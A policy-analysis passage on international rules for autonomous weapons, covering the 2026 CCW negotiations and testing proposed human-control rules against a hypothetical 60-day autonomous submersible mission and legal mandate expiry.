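Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons with excessive or indiscriminate effects. Before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, a group of government experts agreed on the elements of a possible set of rules, but did not decide whether the rules would be binding.

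The United States and Russia weakened that text on 4 September, the last day of the experts' session. RTVI reports that, over about 15 hours of closed talks, they removed a clause on ethical considerations, a requirement that weapons work predictably and reliably, and a requirement that a human verify AI-selected targets before a strike. According to UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, which relies on the same Washington Post report, removing the verification requirement raised the most concern.

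The verification clause was the most useful of the four against outdated orders. A person who had to confirm the frigate as a target on 12 March would have known about the ceasefire. The clause would in effect have put weapons that use AI to select targets under positive control. It would also have ended most missions like the submersible's, because a craft that makes contact once a week can't get a target verified before the ship has gone. The requirements of predictability and reliability would have helped much less, because the submersible that sinks the frigate is predictable and reliable.

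The conference ran from 16 to 20 November. More than 100 states wanted a binding treaty, according to LB.ua, a Ukrainian outlet that drew on the Guardian. But decisions need consensus, and Russia obstructed the talks while the United States declined to support binding rules. Governments instead gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. In Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible.

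News reports on the September text and the November outcome don't mention any limit on how long a weapon may act alone or any duty to deactivate it. Governments could still negotiate a limit, but they would have to agree on a number, as diplomats did for drifting mines in 1907, or on a method for setting one.

### The positions, tested on a 60-day mission

Suppose the submersible goes to sea for 60 days and listens for messages once a week. It makes contact on day 14, and then its receiver fails. The two governments sign a ceasefire on day 20. The table shows how long the submersible could keep attacking ships that its government wants left alone.

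| Rule | What the submersible does | Days of possible unwanted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment before departure, with an end date of day 60 | Carries on as ordered | 40 |
| The 2012 rule on lost communications | Carries on, but only against ships an operator had chosen | 40 |
| Hold fire nine days after the last contact | Stops on day 23 | 3 |
| Hold fire after the first missed contact | Stops on day 21 | 1 |
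| A human verifies every target | Can't attack without contact | 0 |

At the earlier rate of one matching ship every ten days, 40 days expose about four ships.

Defenders of current policy hold that human judgment before deployment can be enough. The directive's wording supports them, because it requires human judgment in the "planning and employment processes" for a weapon without specifying when. Planning ashore can also give staff officers and lawyers days to consider a question that an operator watching a screen might have to settle in seconds. Navies also already fire torpedoes without being expected to approve them a second time after launch.

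But the judgment depends on what the staff know at departure, which becomes less reliable with time. At the rate of four order-changing events a year used earlier, an order has a 99.7% chance of still being right after six hours and only a 52% chance after 60 days. A defender can fairly answer that the staff know this and can set an earlier end date. But that means judgment before departure is enough only for a limited time, and under current policy the commander who wants the mission sets that limit.

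The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a binding treaty that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest. "Unpredictable" could describe either a weapon's software or the consequences of using it. The submersible's software is predictable, because it attacks whatever matches its stored rules. The consequences are much less predictable, since nobody could have known on the first day that a frigate would pass during a truce on day 35. A News reports that the Red Cross worries about the difficulty of predicting and limiting the effects of these weapons, which suggests that it means the consequences. If so, a weapon might be lawful to deploy for a week but unlawful to deploy for two months with identical software.

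Other proposals emphasize supervision. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wants to prohibit weapons that humans can't meaningfully control, and the Senate bill would require supervision and a means of termination. If supervision has to be continuous, the navy can't send the submersible. If weekly contact is enough, the mission is possible, but the supervisor can't reach the submersible once its receiver fails. The requirement also needs a rule for what the submersible does when it misses a contact. Holding fire after the first missed contact limits the damage to one day here, but the submersible would also hold fire when a contact fails at random. If one contact in ten fails this way, it has a 57% chance of missing at least one of its eight contacts, and each time it would hold fire until the next one succeeded.

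The researcher Kate Devitt has proposed advance control directives, written before a mission much as patients write instructions for their future medical care. A commander would have to specify in the directive what the weapon should do if a ceasefire is signed, the government changes or contact is lost. This would probably improve the orders, because staff tend to plan an attack more carefully than they plan how to cancel it. It would also leave a signed record of who had accepted which risk.

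The medical comparison has two weaknesses. A patient's instructions take effect when the patient can no longer speak, and until then the patient can overrule them. On day 35 of the mission, the government can still issue new orders, but the weapon can't receive them. A patient's instructions are much more like Britain's letters of last resort, which are for use when no government survives. A doctor can also consider whether the patient foresaw the present situation, while the submersible can only check whether a stored condition is true.

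Such a document can usefully set a limit on the time since the last contact, such as the nine days worked out earlier. Officials could set that limit for each weapon during the directive's existing senior review, so governments wouldn't have to agree on one number for all. Commanders would object that an enemy who learned the number would know how long to jam. Keeping it secret would avoid that, but then the other side in a ceasefire couldn't tell when the strait was safe.

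### When a legal mandate runs out

Suppose a country's law lets the government use force for 60 days from the start of hostilities without the legislature's consent. If each submersible carries orders that last 60 days, any that leaves after the first day will have orders that outlast the government's authority. One that leaves on day 40 could still be attacking ships 40 days after that authority ended.

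The order given on day 40 was probably defective from the start, as far as it authorized attacks after day 60, because everyone involved knew the date. If so, the staff should load day 60 as the end date, however long the submersible can operate. A government might argue that the order was lawful when given and that nothing later can make it unlawful, but that argument would let any government avoid the limit by sending out its weapons on day 59.

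If the legislature extends the mandate on day 58, a submersible that doesn't receive the update will stop attacking on the original expiry date, although its government wants it to continue. It will miss targets but break no law, and a short message can correct the error. Ending the mandate early is more dangerous, because a submersible that doesn't receive the update can keep attacking without authorization until the expiry date it has stored.

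It may also be unclear whether a submersible that has stopped attacking is still using force. If only firing counts, it can stay in the strait with its weapons off. If waiting while armed also counts, it must be gone by the deadline, so one that needs five days to leave must start by day 55. The law would have to specify which applies, just as the directive would have to specify whether waiting is part of an engagement.

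Officials already put time limits on other permissions. The June memorandum lets agencies keep using certain contractors that violate its policies, but only under exceptions of no more than a year, which agency heads must report in writing. The 2012 directive was due to expire after ten years unless the department renewed it or certified it as current. The department could make a weapon's orders expire in the same way, but much sooner.
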